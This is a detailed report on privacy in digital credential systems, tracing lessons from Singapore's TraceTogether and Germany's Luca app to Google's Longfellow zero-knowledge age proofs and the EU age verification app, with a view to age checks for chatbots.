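TraceTogether was Singapore's national contact-tracing system. The government launched it as a phone app on 20 March 2020 and soon added a small wearable token, partly because the app worked poorly on iPhones. It recorded which users had been near each other, so that health officials could find the people an infected user might have infected. Later, people also needed it to enter shops and restaurants or to show that they were vaccinated.

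That origin limits the comparison with age credentials. Contact tracers need to know who met whom, so the system had to record meetings and let officials identify the people involved, whereas an age check needs only a yes or a no. TraceTogether therefore can't show how well a credential would hide its holder's identity, but it does show that a promise to limit the use of data may not hold once the data has been collected.

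### What the app, the token and the check-ins recorded

Suppose that Maria lives in Singapore in the summer of 2021 and has lunch with a colleague.

1. At the restaurant door she checks in with her app or token. The check-in system, SafeEntry, stores the place and time on a government server.
2. During lunch, her phone and her colleague's exchange Bluetooth signals. Each phone keeps an encrypted record of the encounter for 25 days.
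3. If Maria tests positive, the health ministry texts her a code for uploading her records. If she uses a token, officials collect it.
4. Officials decrypt the records, look up her colleague's details and contact him.

Encryption protected these records from thieves but not from the government. The *Factsheet on TraceTogether* (2020), from the government's Smart Nation programme, emphasised that the records stayed on each user's phone, but a later Smart Nation infographic notes that authorised public officers could decrypt them. The server also held each user's phone number and national identity number. Balakrishnan's *TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration* (2021) states that once a user deregistered and the server deleted these details, nobody could decrypt the records of that user on other people's phones.

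The token had no GPS or internet connection. The *Factsheet* (2020) from MDDI, Singapore's ministry for digital affairs, concluded that "nobody would know where a person has been". This was true of the token alone, but SafeEntry recorded where people had been. From 17 May 2021, venues that required check-in had to use the TraceTogether app or token, according to MDDI's *TraceTogether-Only SafeEntry Brought Forward To 17 May 2021* (2021). *Use of a digital contact tracing system in Singapore* (Chow, Lim and colleagues, 2023) describes how the same system then displayed people's vaccination status at the door.

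### A promise that overlooked the police

In May 2020, 45 percent of respondents to a survey by the pollster Blackbox Research had heard of TraceTogether but not downloaded it, mainly because they didn't want the government to trace their movements. On 5 June Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of the programme, addressed such worries in parliament. He said the ministry would see a user's data only after a positive test, and that "this data is only used for contact tracing" (*TraceTogether Programme*, 2020). In the same speech, he announced that the app now also collected national identity numbers. According to the opposition Workers' Party (2021), several ministers gave similar blanket assurances.

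On 4 January 2021 an MP asked whether the police could use TraceTogether data. Desmond Tan (2021) replied in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used* that they could, because the Criminal Procedure Code let them obtain any data for a criminal investigation. Asia Law Network's *Why is everyone suddenly buzzing about TraceTogether?* quotes the relevant section, which lets a police officer order anyone believed to have access to computer data to produce a copy if the officer considers the data "necessary or desirable" for an investigation.

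The next day, in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*, Balakrishnan (2021) said, "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC when I spoke earlier." He added that the police could get the data only by making someone hand over a phone or token. The section's wording is broader and would presumably also have covered the officials who ran the server. The government had published the app's code so that outsiders could check it, but they couldn't have found this problem by reading the code, because it lay in a general law unrelated to the app.

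On 8 January 2021, the government acknowledged "our error" and promised a new law (MDDI, *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions*).

The police had requested TraceTogether data only once, to investigate a murder in May 2020, and got nothing useful because the suspect hadn't installed the app, according to Tan's *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* (2021). Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, confirmed in *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data* (2022) that this was still the only request in April 2022. The government broke its promise, but there is no sign that it used TraceTogether for mass surveillance.

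### The law of February 2021

The government introduced its bill on 1 February 2021, and parliament debated it the next day. Under the Parliament of Singapore's *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* (2021), public agencies could use identifiable data from TraceTogether and SafeEntry only for contact tracing. The police could demand it only for seven categories of serious offence:

1. unlawful use or possession of explosives, corrosive substances, firearms or dangerous weapons;
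2. terrorism;
3. causing or concealing a death, or deliberately causing life-threatening injury;
4. drug offences punishable with death;
5. escape from custody, if there is reason to believe that the person will cause imminent harm to others;
6. kidnapping, abduction and hostage-taking;
7. serious sexual assault, such as rape.

The law also covered data that the government had already collected, and it overrode any other law that allowed disclosure. People could refuse an order that went beyond these limits. An official who misused the data risked a fine of up to S$20,000, two years in prison, or both.

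This was much better than the June 2020 promise, because a court could enforce it. But it also allowed police access for as long as the data existed. Some MPs immediately asked to add more crimes to the list, including molestation and offences against vulnerable people. Tan agreed that the data would help to solve such crimes but refused, because he considered them less serious than those in the seven categories. Ministers couldn't extend the list by regulation, so any addition needed another act of parliament.

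Singapore could have passed such a law at the start. Australia did so for its own tracing app with the *Privacy Amendment (Public Health Contact Information) Act 2020*, which made it a serious offence to use the data for purposes the law didn't permit.

### Did people stop using it?

Some users said they would use TraceTogether less, according to RSIS's *Some TraceTogether Users Upset with Govt’s Revelation on Police Access to Data* (2021), but adoption kept rising. The figures below come from ministers and from *Public Perception of the Use of Digital Contact-Tracing Tools* (Huang, Tay and colleagues, 2022).

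| Date | Take-up | Context |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | 40% of the population | Use was voluntary |
| December 2020 | Over 70% | In October the government had announced mandatory check-ins |
| 5 January 2021 | 78% | The day after the disclosure |
| 1 February 2021 | Over 80% | The government introduced the new law |
| 30 April 2021 | About 92% of people over six | Two weeks before other forms of check-in ended |

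By the end of April, only 1,155 of 4.9 million users had asked to deregister. This is weak evidence of trust, because people increasingly needed TraceTogether to go to work or a shopping centre. Someone who objected could leave the token at home when they didn't need it and would still appear as a user in the official figures.

There is some survey evidence that opinion got worse. Huang and colleagues interviewed 4,097 patients and visitors at a Singapore hospital between July 2020 and February 2021. They scored the words people used to describe their concerns as positive or negative, and the average was lowest in January 2021. In answers about data security in January and February, about one in six of the phrases they counted concerned the Criminal Procedure Code. But the scores had already fallen after the government announced the mandate in October, and the researchers interviewed different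 people each month. The dip probably reflects anger about police access, though the study can't separate this from resentment of the mandate.

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2024) surveyed users twice for *The Roles of Trust in Government and Sense of Community*, but the first survey began only in January 2021, so the study can't show whether trust fell after the disclosure. People who trusted the government more had fewer privacy concerns six months later. But these concerns barely affected their willingness to keep using TraceTogether (a standardised coefficient of −0.07, compared with 0.53 for the app's perceived benefits). In later interviews, one woman said she felt betrayed by the government, while a man who trusted it said only criminals needed to worry.

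Uploading records was voluntary, so the share of infected people who did it is the best measure of cooperation. Chow and colleagues found that 93.3 percent of people who tested positive between August 2021 and February 2022 had a registered app or token, but only 52.2 percent of those uploaded their data. The study has no upload rate from before the disclosure. Its explanations for the low rate include pandemic fatigue and fewer phone calls from officials encouraging people to upload.

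Uptake therefore didn't fall. Trust probably fell for a while, but nobody measured by how much. A company that requires an age check to use its chatbot will have the same difficulty, because it won't be able to tell from its user numbers how many people object to the check.

### Shutdown and deletion

Most venues stopped requiring TraceTogether on 26 April 2022. In February 2023 the health minister told people they could uninstall the app, and the ministry had by then deleted all identifiable data from its servers, according to the news site Mothership (2023). The programme nevertheless kept registration details, in case a new variant required restarting the system.

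The 2021 law required deletion once a minister decided the system was no longer needed, but it set no deadline for that decision. The minister chose 5 January 2024, over 20 months after most check-ins had ended. MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024) reported that the government had deleted the remaining data, including the registration details, by 1 February, with one exception. Although the police had obtained nothing useful from TraceTogether in the May 2020 murder case, they will keep its data from that case indefinitely because somebody may challenge the conviction or sentence years later.

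The public has to take the government's word for the deletion. Techgoondu's *Contact tracing data deleted in Singapore but audit will add transparency* (2024) called for an audit, noting that about 10 million tourists had also had to use the two systems. Two years later, an MP asked how many cases TraceTogether had identified. The health ministry replied in *Assessing TraceTogether's Contribution to COVID-19 Contact Tracing* (2026) that it no longer had detailed data because it had deleted the records. It could say only that the programme had cost about S$180 million and supplemented manual tracing for about 600,000 quarantine orders. This is consistent with a real deletion, but it also means nobody can now work out what the system achieved. The ministry could have avoided this by first publishing anonymous statistics, as the law allowed.

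### Luca: when officials ignore the law

Germany's Luca app, which recorded visits to restaurants and events, had stronger safeguards on paper than TraceTogether. According to DW's *German police under fire for misuse of COVID app* (2022), the health office and the venue both had to agree before anyone could decrypt a guest's details. German law also banned using those details for anything except contact tracing.

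On 29 November 2021 a man fell as he left a restaurant in Mainz and later died of his injuries. Investigators asked the local health office for the guests' data. The office got the details of 21 people from the operator of the Luca app and gave them to the investigators, and police questioned the guests as possible witnesses, according to LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz's *Nach Erhebung und Nutzung von Kontaktdaten aus der LUCA-App durch die Staatsanwaltschaft* (2022), a statement from the state's data protection commissioner. The commissioner said the prosecutors and the health office evidently either didn't know the law or disregarded it, and the authorities admitted they had broken it.

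The health office reportedly simulated an infection at the restaurant (Murphy, 2022, *Germany's Covid tracing app data used illegally by police*). If so, splitting control between the office and the venue didn't help, because the venue couldn't check whether the infection was real. The operator said it routinely refused police requests, and DW knew of no other case. But an expert quoted in Science Media Center's *Luca-App* had warned in 2021 that other authorities might want the data, since Bavarian police had already used paper contact lists for unrelated investigations.

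Germany's official Corona-Warn-App used a system from Apple and Google in which phones exchanged random codes and each phone checked on its own whether it had been near an infected user. 9to5Mac's *Contact tracing app data misused by police* (2022) points out that this system didn't track locations. It also didn't collect names, so no office could have given the police a list of the restaurant's guests.

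Luca's guests relied on a legal promise, while the Corona-Warn-App was technically unable to disclose its users' names. A legal promise fails if another law overrides it, as in Singapore, or if officials break it, as in Mainz. Neither a court order nor a dishonest official can extract data that a system never collected. The drawback for contact tracing was that health officials couldn't phone the people an infected user had met. Leaving out names is much less of a problem for an age check, because the chatbot company doesn't need to know who the adult is.

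### What could a court demand from an age-credential system?

Suppose Maria has used a credential to prove her age to a chatbot company, and a court wants to know if she uses the chatbot. Whether the court can find out depends on how the credential system is designed and what records each party has kept.

| Who receives the order | What they might have | Does it connect Maria to the chatbot? |
|---|---|---|
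| Issuer | Her identity documents and the signatures it sent her | Not by itself |
| Chatbot company | Her account, the time of the check and the signature she showed | Only if the account identifies her |
| Both, with single-use credentials | Two copies of the same signature | Yes |
| Both, with anonymous credentials | Nothing that matches | Not through the credential |
| Issuer that verifiers contact to check for revocation | A log of those checks | Yes |
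| Maria | Her phone, with any history the wallet keeps | Yes, if there is a history |

The lesson from TraceTogether applies most strongly to single-use credentials. The issuer may promise never to compare its records with a chatbot company's, but a court could order both to hand over their records. Anonymous credentials prevent anyone from matching the two sets of records to identify a user. This protection matters most to someone who uses a chatbot without giving a name, because the age check might otherwise be the only way to identify them.

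An app that is technically unable to collect certain data can also be changed so that it does. TraceTogether began collecting national identity numbers through an ordinary app update less than three months after its launch. A wallet's developer could add a log of visits in the same way, or a new law could require one. Outsiders could notice the change if the code were published and matched the app on people's phones.

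When a system keeps data, the law still affects who can get it. Singapore's 2021 law explicitly overrode other laws that allowed disclosure, whereas such laws take precedence over New York's deletion rule for chatbot companies. But if a company promptly deleted the signature from a single-use credential, a court would have nothing to match against the issuer's records.

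## Google's zero-knowledge proof of age

Anonymous credentials such as the Dutch domestic pass stop an issuer and a verifier from matching their records, but they need a special kind of signature. Mobile driving licences and many other digital IDs use a more common kind, called ECDSA. *Anonymous Credentials from ECDSA* (2024), by the Google researchers Matteo Frigo and abhi shelat, describes a way to get similar privacy from ECDSA signatures, in a system named Longfellow. Google published the code in July 2025, as Stapelberg announced in *Opening up ‘Zero-Knowledge Proof’ technology to promote privacy in age assurance* (2025).

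### What an ordinary digital ID gives away

Mobile driving licences and SD-JWT credentials, their counterpart on the web, both rely on a signed list of hashes, each made from one fact and a random number called a salt. Here is a licence for Maria with three facts and invented, shortened numbers:

| Fact | Random number | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| Name: Maria Silva | 7391 | a41f |
| Born: 3 May 1992 | 2086 | 09c7 |
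| Over 18: yes | 5518 | e2b6 |

The issuer signs the three hashes together with the public key of Maria's phone (6d20), which produces the signature 88d3. When Maria opens the chatbot, her phone sends the hashes, the key, the signature, the fact "over 18: yes" and the random number 5518. The company's server hashes the fact with the random number, gets e2b6 and finds it among the three hashes. The server can't work out her name or birth date because it doesn't have 7391 or 2086, the random numbers hashed with them.

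At an airport, Maria's phone reveals her name and 7391 instead, but it has to send the same three hashes, key and signature. The airport and the chatbot company now have five identical numbers. Any one of them is enough to identify Maria if the two compare records, so hiding only the signature wouldn't help.

Single-use batches give each verifier different numbers, but the issuer has seen all of them. In a presentation on the EU's planned identity wallet, the cryptographer Lehmann therefore says this method cannot stop issuers and verifiers from linking a user's visits. *libZK* (Frigo, shelat and colleagues, 2026) quotes the wallet's own technical framework, which reaches the same conclusion and names zero-knowledge proofs as the only workable remedy.

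### What the phone proves

With Longfellow, Maria's phone sends none of the five numbers. It sends a proof that it has them and that they fit together. Frigo and shelat (2025), in *ZK Credentials from ECDSA*, spell out the exact statement. The phone and the company both know the issuer's public key, the label "age_over_18", the current time and a record of the current session, which includes a fresh challenge from the company. The phone proves that it holds a document that meets four conditions:

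1. The issuer's signature on the document is valid.
2. The document contains the hash of a random number, the label "age_over_18" and the value "True".
3. The document names a device key, and that key has signed the record of this session.
4. The current time falls within the document's period of validity.

The third condition ties the proof to Maria's phone and prevents anyone from reusing a recorded proof in another session. The phone has to hide the device signature too, because to check it directly the company would need the device key, which is the same at every site. The phone also hides the exact start and end of the licence's validity, since few licences would have the same ones.

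The company does see the issuer's public key, so it learns, for example, that Maria's licence comes from Massachusetts. This reveals little about her, because millions of people have a Massachusetts licence. The key would reveal more if the issuer were small. As with the Dutch pass, it would also reveal more if the issuer used it for only one person.

### Turning the statement into a circuit

Cryptographers can prove that a calculation has a certain result without revealing its inputs. They first have to write the calculation as an arithmetic circuit, a fixed series of additions and multiplications that outputs zero only if the statement being proved is true. For the statement "I know two numbers whose product is 35", the circuit would multiply the two numbers and subtract 35, so someone who knows 5 and 7 can make it output zero.

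The same approach works for a driving licence, though the circuit is enormous. The hash function SHA-256 operates on single bits, and simple arithmetic can express these operations. For bits a and b, a × b is 1 only when both are 1, and 1 − a swaps 0 and 1. Checking an ECDSA signature already consists mostly of adding and multiplying large numbers.

ECDSA signatures were nevertheless the main obstacle. Their arithmetic uses remainders after division by a particular prime number. Earlier proof systems used a different prime and had to simulate the signature's arithmetic, which was very slow. Frigo and shelat cite a system that took 140 seconds to prove knowledge of a single signature and needed 973 megabytes of parameters. They adapted their own system to use the signature's prime directly, which cut the number of values the phone had to process to about a fiftieth. The hash function operates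 on bits, which need another kind of arithmetic, so Longfellow uses two circuits and checks that both received the same document.

### Checking a proof without seeing the signature

Longfellow combines two existing techniques. Sumcheck verifies a long calculation step by step, and Ligero commits the phone to secret values and proves things about them. In the technical specification, Frigo and shelat (2026), in *Longfellow ZK*, describe how they fit together:

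1. The phone puts its secret values and some random numbers in a table and sends the company a hash that fixes the table's contents. From then on, it can't change the table without the company noticing.
2. The phone and the company work backwards through the circuit, beginning with the claim that the output is zero. At each layer, a random challenge turns the claim into one about the layer before. A false claim almost always leads to another false claim, all the way back to the inputs.
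3. The phone's answers could reveal something about the inputs, so it adds one of the random numbers from the table to each answer.
4. The phone uses Ligero to prove that the answers would pass the check without the added numbers. The company tests this by looking at a few randomly chosen columns of the table.

The way the phone fills in the table keeps these columns from revealing the secrets. Suppose one of the secret values is 5. The phone picks a random number, say 3, and draws a straight line with height 3 at position 0 and height 5 at position 1. At positions 2, 3 and 4, the line has heights 7, 9 and 11, and the phone puts only these in the table. A company that looks at position 3 sees a 9, but a secret of 7 and a random number of 6 would also have produced a 9 there, and so would any other secret with the right random number.

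The lines also make cheating difficult. Two different lines cross at most once, so if a dishonest user replaces the 5 with another secret after step 1, at most one position will still be right. Longfellow uses curves that each hold many secrets, but they work the same way.

So many rounds of questions and answers would be slow over the internet. The phone therefore computes the challenges itself by hashing what it has committed to so far, and sends the whole proof in a single message. The user can't choose convenient challenges because nobody can predict the hash.

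Ligero could prove the statement without sumcheck, but then the table would need to include every intermediate result of the calculation. Frigo and shelat estimate that adding sumcheck makes the table 25 to 100 times smaller.

### Speed, size and security

A Pixel 6 Pro phone took 1.2 seconds to make the proof for a mobile driving licence, and checking the proof took about half as long. The other measurements below come from Frigo and colleagues, who presented an update in July 2026, and from the benchmarks Google publishes with the code.

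| What is proved | Device | Making the proof | Checking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full statement about a licence | Pixel 6 Pro | 1.2 s | 0.6 s |
| One ECDSA signature | Mac M4 | 0.017 s | 0.010 s |
| Two ECDSA signatures | Mac M4 | 0.027 s | 0.016 s |
| SHA-256 hash of about 2,100 bytes | Mac M1 Pro | 0.244 s | not given |
| One ML-DSA-44 signature | Mac M4 | 0.858 s | not given |

Hashing is now the slow part. For a document about the size of a licence, it takes roughly nine times as long as both signatures together, and the difference between the two computers explains only some of that gap. A credential containing only an age would be much shorter and so faster to prove. The July update also reports that better algorithms have increased speed by over 20 percent, which would bring the phone's time down to about one second.

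A proof is about 300 kilobytes, which is over 100 times the size of the licence but no larger than many pictures on the web. Neither the time nor the size should matter much for a check that a user passes once per account.

Longfellow's security relies only on the hash function. Many faster or more compact proof systems need public parameters that someone computes from a secret, and anyone who kept that secret could forge proofs. Longfellow has no such parameters. It also avoids the kind of mathematics that a large quantum computer could break, but the ECDSA signatures on the licences rely on it. The owner of such a computer could therefore forge a licence and make a valid proof from it. ML-DSA-44 is a newer signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and the last row of the table suggests that Longfellow could handle it, but much more slowly.

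Cascudo, Hazay and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Security Analysis of Longfellow ZK*, checked the theory and found that the chosen settings aim for more than 115 bits of security. Roughly speaking, a forger would need 2¹¹⁵ attempts, far more than any computer could make. Three of the four reviewers work for Ligero Inc., and two of those three helped invent the Ligero technique, so they are well qualified to find a mistake but less independent than the title suggests.

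An error in the code is more likely than one in the theory. If the programmers forgot one of the four conditions, a teenager might be able to prove adulthood with a fake or expired document, and the company couldn't tell the proof from a real one. The security firm Trail of Bits found serious problems in the code, and Google has corrected them. According to the July update, the non-profit Internet Security Research Group has written a second, compatible version, and computers have formally checked parts of the system.

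### Why it works with existing IDs

A government that already issues mobile driving licences can keep signing the same document, and the phone stores the same device key. Only the wallet app and the website need new software. In *Longfellow Zero Knowledge Credentials*, Frigo, Geoghegan and Shelat present this as one of the main advantages.

Idemix and BBS would require new signatures from every issuer. They are also harder to tie to a phone, because the secure chips in today's phones support ECDSA but not the operations these credentials need for device binding. According to IETF's *ECDSA-PoP* (2026), a draft internet standard, this hardware limitation was a key reason the first version of the EU wallet uses batches of single-use credentials. Frigo and shelat estimate that changing the chips and the system software around them takes about five years.

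A disadvantage of this compatibility is that Maria's phone can also present her licence, which is still an ordinary one, in the ordinary way, with all five identifying numbers. A website's operator can request the ordinary version if they haven't installed the new software or would like to recognise visitors. Unless the law requires the private version, whether she gets it depends on the wallet's settings and the operator's choice.

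### Which wallets and services use it?

Google supports the proofs in Google Wallet and in Credential Manager, the part of Android that passes a website's request to a wallet. Google's *An age assurance tool for Europe and beyond* describes the technology as available now to prove that someone is over 18. But Europa Press' *Google Wallet permitirá verificar la edad sin compartir información personal* (2026) reported in July that Google was still working on a Wallet feature for private age checks, so most people probably can't use the technology yet.

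Google's proof of age is limited by how many people have a suitable ID in their digital wallet. US states are adding their licences slowly (Li, 2026, *Where Google Wallet state IDs are available on Android*). In Europe, Google planned to let people in Estonia, France, Ireland, Italy and Spain create an ID pass from their passport from summer 2026 (Biometric Update, *Google expands Wallet with digital IDs and age credentials in EU*). Users have to scan the passport and record a video selfie (Campbell, 2026, *Google Wallet ID passes will be available in select EU states*). The website that later receives the proof receives neither the scan nor the video, but someone still has to collect both first.

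Banks could reach people faster because they already know their customers' ages. In July 2025 the German savings banks, Sparkasse, became Google's first national partner for age credentials in the EU (Stapelberg, *We are announcing Sparkasse as our first national credential partner*, 2025). The group has 343 regional banks and over 50 million customers. Zero-knowledge proofs are especially useful here because many people would rather their bank didn't know which age-restricted sites they visit.

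Frigo and colleagues list the EU age verification project and two open-source wallets, wwWallet and Multipaz, under "external interest". Being listed doesn't mean that any of them offers the proofs to the public yet.

It is unclear whether any chatbot accepts these proofs. But a Longfellow proof would count as an anonymous method under New York's law, and California's draft rules explicitly permit such proofs. Liu and Scheffler found that 13 of the 25 US states with age-check laws for pornography explicitly accept digital IDs. Websites in those states have a reason to install the software, and chatbot companies could then use the same tools.

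### Checking for cancelled IDs in private

The proof shows that Maria's licence hasn't expired, but it doesn't show whether the issuer has cancelled it. The simplest solution is to make the digital licence valid for only 30 days and renew it automatically. Frigo and shelat think this isn't enough, presumably because someone could use a stolen phone to pass age checks for weeks.

Frigo and shelat propose that the issuer list cancelled licence numbers in ascending order and sign each pair of neighbours. If the numbers 120, 450 and 800 are cancelled and Maria's is 500, her phone proves that it has a signed pair with one number below hers and one above, without revealing the pair (450 and 800) or her own number. The owner of licence 450 can't do this, because no signed pair has 450 strictly between its two numbers. They calculate that listing cancelled licences is about 100 times more efficient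 than listing valid ones if fewer than 1 percent are cancelled.

*ShadowPath* instead uses a tree of hashes with a place for every credential. The issuer publishes the tree's top hash, which changes if anything below it changes. Maria's phone downloads the same list of cancellations as everyone else's, rebuilds the part of the tree around her credential and proves that the credential isn't cancelled. The verifier chooses which version of the tree the phone must use, so Maria can't use one from before a cancellation. Neither she nor the verifier asks the issuer about her credential.

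The researchers built this into a modified version of the EU's reference wallet and completed 60 test presentations. The median time from request to decision was 2.3 seconds, including the proof of the credential itself. A second kind of tree was slower, even though it needs shorter paths.

The privacy analysis has important gaps. The paper shows that the proofs themselves add nothing that would link two visits. But each proof comes with a public number that the phone computes from a hidden identifier, and the paper doesn't establish that these numbers are unlinkable. It also excludes the case in which the issuer and verifier work together. The verifier knows the other inputs to the public number, so with its help an issuer that knew the hidden identifiers could recompute the number for every holder until one matched. ShadowPath therefore doesn't yet give age checks the protection that Longfellow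 gives the rest of the credential.

For chatbots, the 30-day limit may be enough without a cancellation list, since a thief who uses a stolen phone to get an unrestricted chatbot does little harm. Relying on the limit alone reveals nothing about individual visits, as long as the phone renews the credential on a fixed schedule rather than just before showing it.

### The EFF's objections

EFF has criticised the use of zero-knowledge proofs for age checks in two posts. The first, from July 2025, is about what websites can still find out. The second, *Zero-Knowledge Proofs Aren't Age Verification Silver Bullets* (Barnett, August 2026), is mainly about issuers and central control.

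In the first post, EFF pointed out that the proofs don't stop a website from asking for more facts than it needs or from asking repeatedly. This applies to both Longfellow and ordinary selective disclosure. The best answer is a separate credential that contains only the user's age, so that there is nothing more to request. A law could also forbid companies to ask for more. New York's rule comes close by letting companies use the information only to determine age, but it doesn't stop them from asking for a name.

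EFF also objected that a website still sees the visitor's network address and details of their device. A website gets these with or without an age check, so they are no reason to prefer a passport upload or a face scan to a proof. But they matter to anyone who hopes to be anonymous. If Maria connects from home, her internet provider can usually tell a court who was using the address. The proof adds only the fact that an adult was using it.

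The second post argues that the issuer could track every use of a credential. Iain Corby, who heads the trade association of age verification providers, replied that a properly designed system can prevent this, and that audits against international standards can show whether it does. His members sell age checks, but he is right that design can prevent tracking. With Longfellow, the phone doesn't contact the issuer during a visit, and the website receives no number that the issuer could recognise. EFF's objection still applies to ordinary digital IDs, and to any app that promises zero-knowledge proofs but hasn't switched them on. EFF says they were switched off in the public version of the EU's age verification app in August.

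Maria also has to trust her wallet not to keep a list of the websites that ask for her age, because the proof can't prevent that. Google, which makes Google Wallet, also sells advertising and runs its own chatbot. A choice of wallets would help by letting people who distrust Google use another one.

EFF argues more broadly that a few issuers would control access to much of the internet, and that a government could pressure them to cut someone off. *The limits of zero-knowledge for age-verification*, by Celi, Den Hartog and Haddadi of the browser company Brave, raises similar concerns about exclusion and new points of control. Corby replies that the proofs don't require a single issuer. If banks, governments and mobile operators all issue credentials, a person rejected by one can try another. But websites then have to trust even the weakest issuer, and people without documents may be rejected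 by all of them. A chatbot user who lost the credential would usually get the restricted version or have to take a face scan, which is much less serious than losing access altogether.

The August post also describes how a researcher tricked the EU app into accepting the same "over 18" token repeatedly. Longfellow's session challenge blocks that trick, but an adult could still let their phone answer challenges for hundreds of teenagers, and unlinkability would make this hard to notice. Frigo and shelat offer a partial remedy: the phone computes a pseudonym that stays the same at one website but is different at every other. The website could then limit each credential to a few accounts. However, it could also tell that those accounts belong to the same person, though not who that person is.

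## The EU age verification app

The European Commission chose Longfellow, Google's proof system, for a project meant to let every adult in the EU prove their age online for free. The EU age verification app is a blueprint, made up of a technical specification and the code of a sample app, that each country can use to build its own app or add age checks to its EU Digital Identity Wallet. How well the app protects its users therefore depends on both the blueprint and how each government uses it. The Swedish company Scytales and Germany's T-Systems develop the blueprint for the Commission, according to Biometric Update's *EU updates age verification blueprint app amid debate on social media restrictions*.

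### From a passport to a "yes"

If Maria lived in Italy, one of the pilot countries, she would use the app like this:

1. She installs the app and proves her age to an issuer, such as a government agency. She can use a national electronic ID, a passport or an identity card. The blueprint also allows for apps that already know her age, such as her bank's, and for activation in person.
2. If she uses her passport, the phone reads its chip. Software compares her face with the passport photo and checks that a live person is in front of the camera.
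3. The issuer checks that the request comes from a genuine copy of the app and sends it 30 proofs of age, valid for up to three months. Each proof states only that its holder is over 18.
4. She opens a chatbot's website, which asks for a proof. The app shows her which site is asking, and she approves with a PIN or fingerprint.
5. The website checks the issuer's signature against an EU list of trusted issuers. It doesn't contact the issuer, so the issuer doesn't learn of the visit.

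The first step comes from the European Commission's *Blueprint for an age verification solution to help protect minors online*. The rest follows the Commission's *Threat Model*, which lists 24 ways the system could fail and rates how serious each is.

The website doesn't receive Maria's name, birth date or photo, and it can't ask for them because the credential contains only her age. This removes one of the EFF's worries about using a driving licence for age checks.

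Any website can request a proof without registering first or asking for permission, so a chatbot company in California could accept the proofs. A dishonest site could request a proof it doesn't need, but the Commission accepts that risk because the site would learn only that the visitor is an adult.

### Why thirty proofs?

The app shows each ordinary signed proof only once and then deletes it, so two websites have no numbers in common to match. The same is true of other credentials issued in single-use batches.

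The dates on the proofs could also let websites track users. An example in the European Commission's *Annex A*, an older version of the technical profile, gives the time of signing to the second. If all 30 proofs in a batch had the same time, two websites could use it to recognise Maria, since few people enrol in the same second. The specification tells issuers to make the times less precise.

| Part of an ordinary proof | Can two websites match it? | Can a website and the issuer match it? |
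|---|---|---|
| "Over 18" | No, millions of people share it | No |
| Signature, random number, hash and device key | No, they differ in each proof | Yes, if the issuer kept a copy |
| Dates | Only if they are too precise | Only if they are too precise |
| Name of the issuer | Shows only the likely country | Shows only the likely country |

Thirty proofs in three months, or one every three days, is plenty for a chatbot that checks each account once. But the European Commission's *Developer Guide* also allows websites to check at every session. Someone who used such a site every day would run out of proofs within a month and have to prove their age to the issuer again.

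The second row of the table shows the main weakness. EDRi's *Why the EU age-verification tool does not solve privacy concerns* argues that batches make tracking harder but not impossible, and that nobody should call them privacy-preserving on their own.

The European Commission rates this risk as low. It argues that an issuer would have to secretly keep copies of the proofs, and that issuers are regulated and audited. The specification doesn't require issuers to keep a permanent record, but EDRi objects that it doesn't forbid it. The threat model does call for each country to adopt a policy against keeping copies.

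The Commission's argument is weaker against a change in the rules than against issuers that break them. Singapore's police had a legal right to TraceTogether data under a general law that the minister had overlooked. A government could similarly require issuers by law to keep copies, and the ordinary proofs would then identify their users without any change to the app.

### Are zero-knowledge proofs required?

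With a zero-knowledge proof, the website receives nothing that the issuer could match with its records. In the older specification, apps and websites "SHOULD" support these proofs, which in technical standards means a recommendation. EDRi criticised this wording, and the European Commission changed it in August 2026. According to the Commission's *EU Age Verification Blueprint*, zero-knowledge proofs are now the mandatory way to present an age credential, with ordinary proofs as the fallback.

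The fallback to ordinary proofs is a large exception to the use of zero-knowledge proofs. A phone that can't make a zero-knowledge proof sends one of its 30 ordinary proofs instead, and a website isn't allowed to reject it for that reason. According to the European Commission's guide for websites, the website also receives an ordinary proof if the browser doesn't support the standard interface for digital credentials.

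The fallback lets people with older phones use the system, and if someone finds a flaw in Longfellow, the Commission can switch it off without stopping all age checks. But the fallback gives people with older equipment less privacy, much as the Dutch paper pass did. A national app could at least tell its users which kind of proof it is about to send.

The published versions of the sample app lagged behind the specification. In April 2026, zero-knowledge proofs were ready to activate on Android phones but missing on iPhones, according to Biometric Update's *Breaking down the European Commission's white label age verification app*. The EFF found in August that they were still switched off in the public version. The Commission's guide describes support across browsers and apps as "still evolving". It is unclear how many people will get zero-knowledge proofs when the national apps launch.

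### April 2026: ready, broken, fixed

On 15 April 2026, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced that the app was technically ready and would soon be available to citizens (European Commission, *European age verification app to keep children safe online*, 2026). heise online's *EU ID App for Minors* reports that the project builds on the COVID certificate and quotes von der Leyen describing the app as "completely anonymous – users cannot be traced".

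That description was overstated, because iPhone users could get only ordinary proofs at the time, which an issuer and a website could match if they worked together.

Within hours, the security consultant Paul Moore reported that the app left sensitive data on the phone without proper protection, and claimed to have broken into the app in under two minutes. The app's PIN wasn't tied to the data it was supposed to protect, so someone with control of the phone could bypass it and use the owner's proofs. Baptiste Robert, a French security researcher, confirmed many of the findings and said the fingerprint check could fail in a similar way, according to a Politico article reposted in Privacy Guides Community's *‘No more excuses’* (2026).

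The Commission replied that the researchers had tested a demonstration version meant only for developers, and that it had fixed the flaw. SOFX's *EU Declared Age App Ready While GitHub Flagged It Unfit* notes that von der Leyen's announcement hadn't mentioned this limitation. Moore and Olivier Blazy, a cryptographer on a French digital identity task force, said they had tested the latest published code. A Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, then said, "When we say it's a final version, it's still a demo version."

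A corrected version appeared on 17 April, according to Mysterium VPN, which sells VPN services. On 29 April the European Commission said the blueprint was final and urged governments to adopt it quickly (Reuters' *EU urges fast rollout of age-verification app to protect minors online* (2026)). In its own announcement that day, the Commission also advised them to have independent experts examine the security of their apps.

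The Commission was right that a sample app is not a finished product, and the flaw probably harmed few people, if any, because the national apps had not launched. But the public had heard that the app was ready. A lock that doesn't protect the data behind it is also a basic mistake that an outside review would probably have found before the announcement.

### Faults that a patch can't fix

The April flaw was a coding mistake that programmers fixed in days. Other weaknesses come from the design, and removing them would sacrifice some privacy or convenience.

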